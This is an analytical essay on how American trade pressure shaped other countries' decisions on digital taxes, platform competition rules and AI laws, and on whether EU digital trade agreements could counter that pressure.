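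In June 2024, Japan passed a smartphone law that requires Apple and Google to allow other companies' app stores and payment systems on phones and bars them from favouring their own services in search results. Apple allowed rival app stores only in the EU until December 2025, when it opened iPhones in Japan to them. The Japanese law is easier for Washington to tolerate than the EU's Digital Markets Act because it covers only smartphones, allows restrictions that protect security or children, and sets fines at 20% of the relevant sales in Japan instead of a share of worldwide turnover.

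The UK refused to give up its digital tax, which raises about £800 million a year, and still got a trade deal in May 2025. Meyers argues that British ministers were good at presenting their own policy choices as concessions to Trump. For example, the UK had been considering a more targeted approach to online competition since 2019, and its regulator became more cautious after critics attacked its attempt to block Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision in 2023. In October 2025 the regulator nevertheless brought Google's search engine and the mobile platforms of Apple and Google under the new competition regime. The United States suspended a technology partnership with the UK that December, reportedly in part over the digital tax.

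### What predicts holding firm?

Market size does not explain these results. Canada's and Brazil's economies are about the same size, yet Canada dropped its tax within days and Brazil went ahead with its bill while under investigation. India and the UK are also close in size, but India abolished its levy and the UK kept its tax.

Dependence on American buyers better explains the extreme cases. Canada relies on them most and gave in fastest, while Brazil relies on them least and resisted most openly. But India, Japan and South Korea each send roughly a fifth of their exports to the United States, and they behaved quite differently from one another.

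The ability to retaliate explains even less. Canada put 25% tariffs on about C$60 billion of American goods in March 2025, and most of those tariffs were still in place when it gave up its digital tax. Japan and the UK kept their rules without retaliating. Retaliation did not save Canada's tax, though it may have prevented greater losses.

Defence ties to the United States don't explain which countries went ahead with EU-style rules either. Japan hosts more American troops than any other country, yet it put its smartphone law into effect on schedule. India has no American defence guarantee that it could lose by adopting such rules.

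Domestic support fits the pattern best. Canadian business groups had campaigned against their own country's tax, and Korean internet companies opposed the platform bill. In Brazil, Trump's demands over the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro made defiance popular. But support is the hardest of these factors to measure, and it is easy to find in retrospect wherever a government held firm. The comparison can rule out simple answers, but six countries are too few to establish which of at least five possible explanations is right.

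The kind of rule also seems to matter. A digital tax raises a known amount, so a finance minister can compare it with the cost of a tariff, and few voters notice if the tax disappears. Conduct rules benefit businesses such as app developers and online shops, which will complain if the government drops the rules. Both conduct laws that had already been enacted, in Japan and the UK, survived. South Korea's bills were easier to stall because they had not become law when the threats came.

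### Does pressure work only on small economies?

CSIS concludes that American pressure works on small economies but is less effective on large ones with strong domestic support for regulation. Its main examples of resistance are Brazil and South Korea.

Canada is a clear exception to the study's conclusion. It has one of the world's ten largest economies, but the study does not discuss it. South Korea fits the conclusion only if keeping a bill under consideration counts as resistance. It has abandoned its most ambitious plan and made a promise that explicitly mentions platform regulation, which the ten agreements do not. Small countries are also a weaker example of success than they look, because several promised not to impose taxes they didn't already have.

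CSIS is right about binding commitments. Indonesia, with output of about $1.4 trillion in 2024, is the largest economy to sign an agreement with both clauses. The EU, India, Japan and South Korea have so far accepted only frameworks, according to a March 2026 list in Opportimes' *The 8 Trade Reconciliation Agreements (ART) signed by the United States* (2026). Larger economies have avoided permanent legal restrictions on their digital policy, but some changed that policy anyway.

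### Have AI laws fared better?

South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, although parliament could have cited the new trade deal the month before as a reason to delay it. Like the AI Act, the law places extra duties on "high-impact" uses, such as health care and hiring, and on the most powerful models. But the duties on models apply only to those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the European threshold. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

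In December 2025, Vietnam passed a law that sorts AI systems by risk, while it was negotiating with Washington over a 20% tariff. Brazil's Senate had approved an EU-style bill a year earlier, but the lower house had not voted on it by the end of 2025. Japan instead passed a law in May 2025 that promotes AI and contains no fines.

Canada and the UK moved away from EU-style rules. Canada's AI bill died when its parliament was suspended in January 2025, two weeks before Trump took office, and the minister later put in charge of AI said he wanted less emphasis on regulation. According to Meyers, the UK shelved a plan to make companies hand over large models for testing, after an outcry from mostly American developers. By July 2025, the UK government was again talking about "comprehensive" legislation.

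Tariffs therefore explain little of the slowdown. South Korea and Vietnam were exposed to them and legislated anyway. Trump had already threatened Canada with a 25% tariff when its AI bill died, but the threat was over migration and drugs, not AI, and no new tariff was yet in force. The US state of Colorado faced no foreign tariff threat, yet in August 2025 it postponed its 2024 law on high-risk AI after businesses complained about the burden. Doubts about whether such laws are workable and fear of losing investment seem to have mattered more than tariffs. The EU added to those doubts in November 2025 when it proposed delaying its own high-risk rules.

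AI laws may also attract less American pressure because they apply to local banks, hospitals and employers as well as to American developers, which makes them harder to call discriminatory. Some provisions of the trade agreements still affect these laws. Jordan's agreement bars the government from demanding source code as a condition of doing business, though regulators can require it for a specific investigation. Under those terms, an AI law could let officials inspect a system after an accident but could not require every developer to submit its code before launch.

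### Why can EU influence shrink while EU laws stand?

A government deciding whether to adopt EU-style rules weighs the losses its own country could suffer. When Canada considered its digital tax, the United States threatened Canadian exports, and the EU could not have used the Anti-Coercion Instrument on Canada's behalf. Washington can therefore discourage other governments from copying the DMA, one country at a time, while the DMA itself remains in force.

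In Bradford's account, exporters that follow EU rules worldwide have a motive to seek similar laws elsewhere. Apple and Google lack that motive because they limit most of their DMA changes to Europe. They also have a strong reason to oppose such laws, because each one would cost them commissions in another market. The spread of EU-style platform rules now depends mostly on governments that want them for their own reasons.

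If fewer countries copy EU rules, companies could become less likely to apply them worldwide, but this effect is probably small, so an abandoned bill in South Korea matters mainly to people there. The hypothetical phone maker pays €100 million a year to keep a separate European version and would lose €3 billion in commissions by offering that version everywhere. If countries responsible for half of those commissions passed the same rule, the company would still lose €1.5 billion by offering the European version in the rest. If the cost of separate versions stayed the same, a single version would become cheaper only after countries responsible for about 97% of the commissions passed the rule.

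### Could the EU respond with digital trade agreements?

The EU has begun to sign its own digital trade agreements. It signed one with Singapore in 2025 and concluded talks with South Korea the same year. It concluded negotiations with Canada on 30 October 2026, less than eight months after they began, according to the European Commission's *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement* (2026). The agreement with Canada still needs to be signed and approved. It protects data flows between the two sides, supports electronic contracts and invoices, and sets rules against spam and misleading online sales.

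The agreement could help keep the EU's and Canada's privacy and consumer rules compatible, which is useful but much more modest than exporting the EU's platform laws. It would not make Canada adopt a version of the DMA or restore its digital tax.

Stienon thinks such agreements may even do harm. They often restrict what governments can demand to know about source code, and they forbid discrimination against the other side's companies. She argues that because nearly all the dominant platforms are American, such language helps them portray any platform law as discriminatory. She wants the EU to stop signing agreements that limit its future choices and to develop common principles with other democracies separately.

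Her objection applies more directly to agreements with the United States than to those with the EU. A treaty between the EU and Canada protects European and Canadian companies, and the EU would have little reason to challenge a Canadian law that resembled its own. The limits on access to source code are a better reason for concern, since regulators may need to examine AI systems in ways that today's negotiators can't foresee.

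At the WTO, 67 members back an agreement on electronic commerce, but the United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan have questioned its legal status, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026).

The American agreements could also make some countries hesitate before signing with the EU.

| Partners of the United States | If they plan a digital trade deal with certain other countries |
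|---|---|
| Malaysia, Cambodia | Must consult the United States first |
| Indonesia | Must communicate with the United States first |
| Bangladesh, Guatemala, Jordan, Taiwan | The United States may end its own agreement with them |
| Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador | No such clause |

These clauses seem to be aimed mainly at China. Taiwan's applies only to countries on a list of adversaries in U.S. law, so a deal with the EU would not trigger it. Most of the others refer to a country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests" without defining the phrase. Washington would struggle to describe the EU that way, but a small government that depends on American buyers might still ask Washington before signing a deal with the EU.

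Ordinary trade agreements would address the pressure more directly, because they give countries other places to sell. In January 2026 the EU signed a deal with the South American bloc Mercosur, which includes Brazil, and concluded one with India. Greer dismissed closer trade between Canada and the EU, saying that "low-growth plus low-growth is still low-growth". He has an interest in that argument, but current trade figures support it. Canada sold the EU €8.6 billion of digitally delivered services in 2025, while its goods exports to the United States are worth more than forty times as much.
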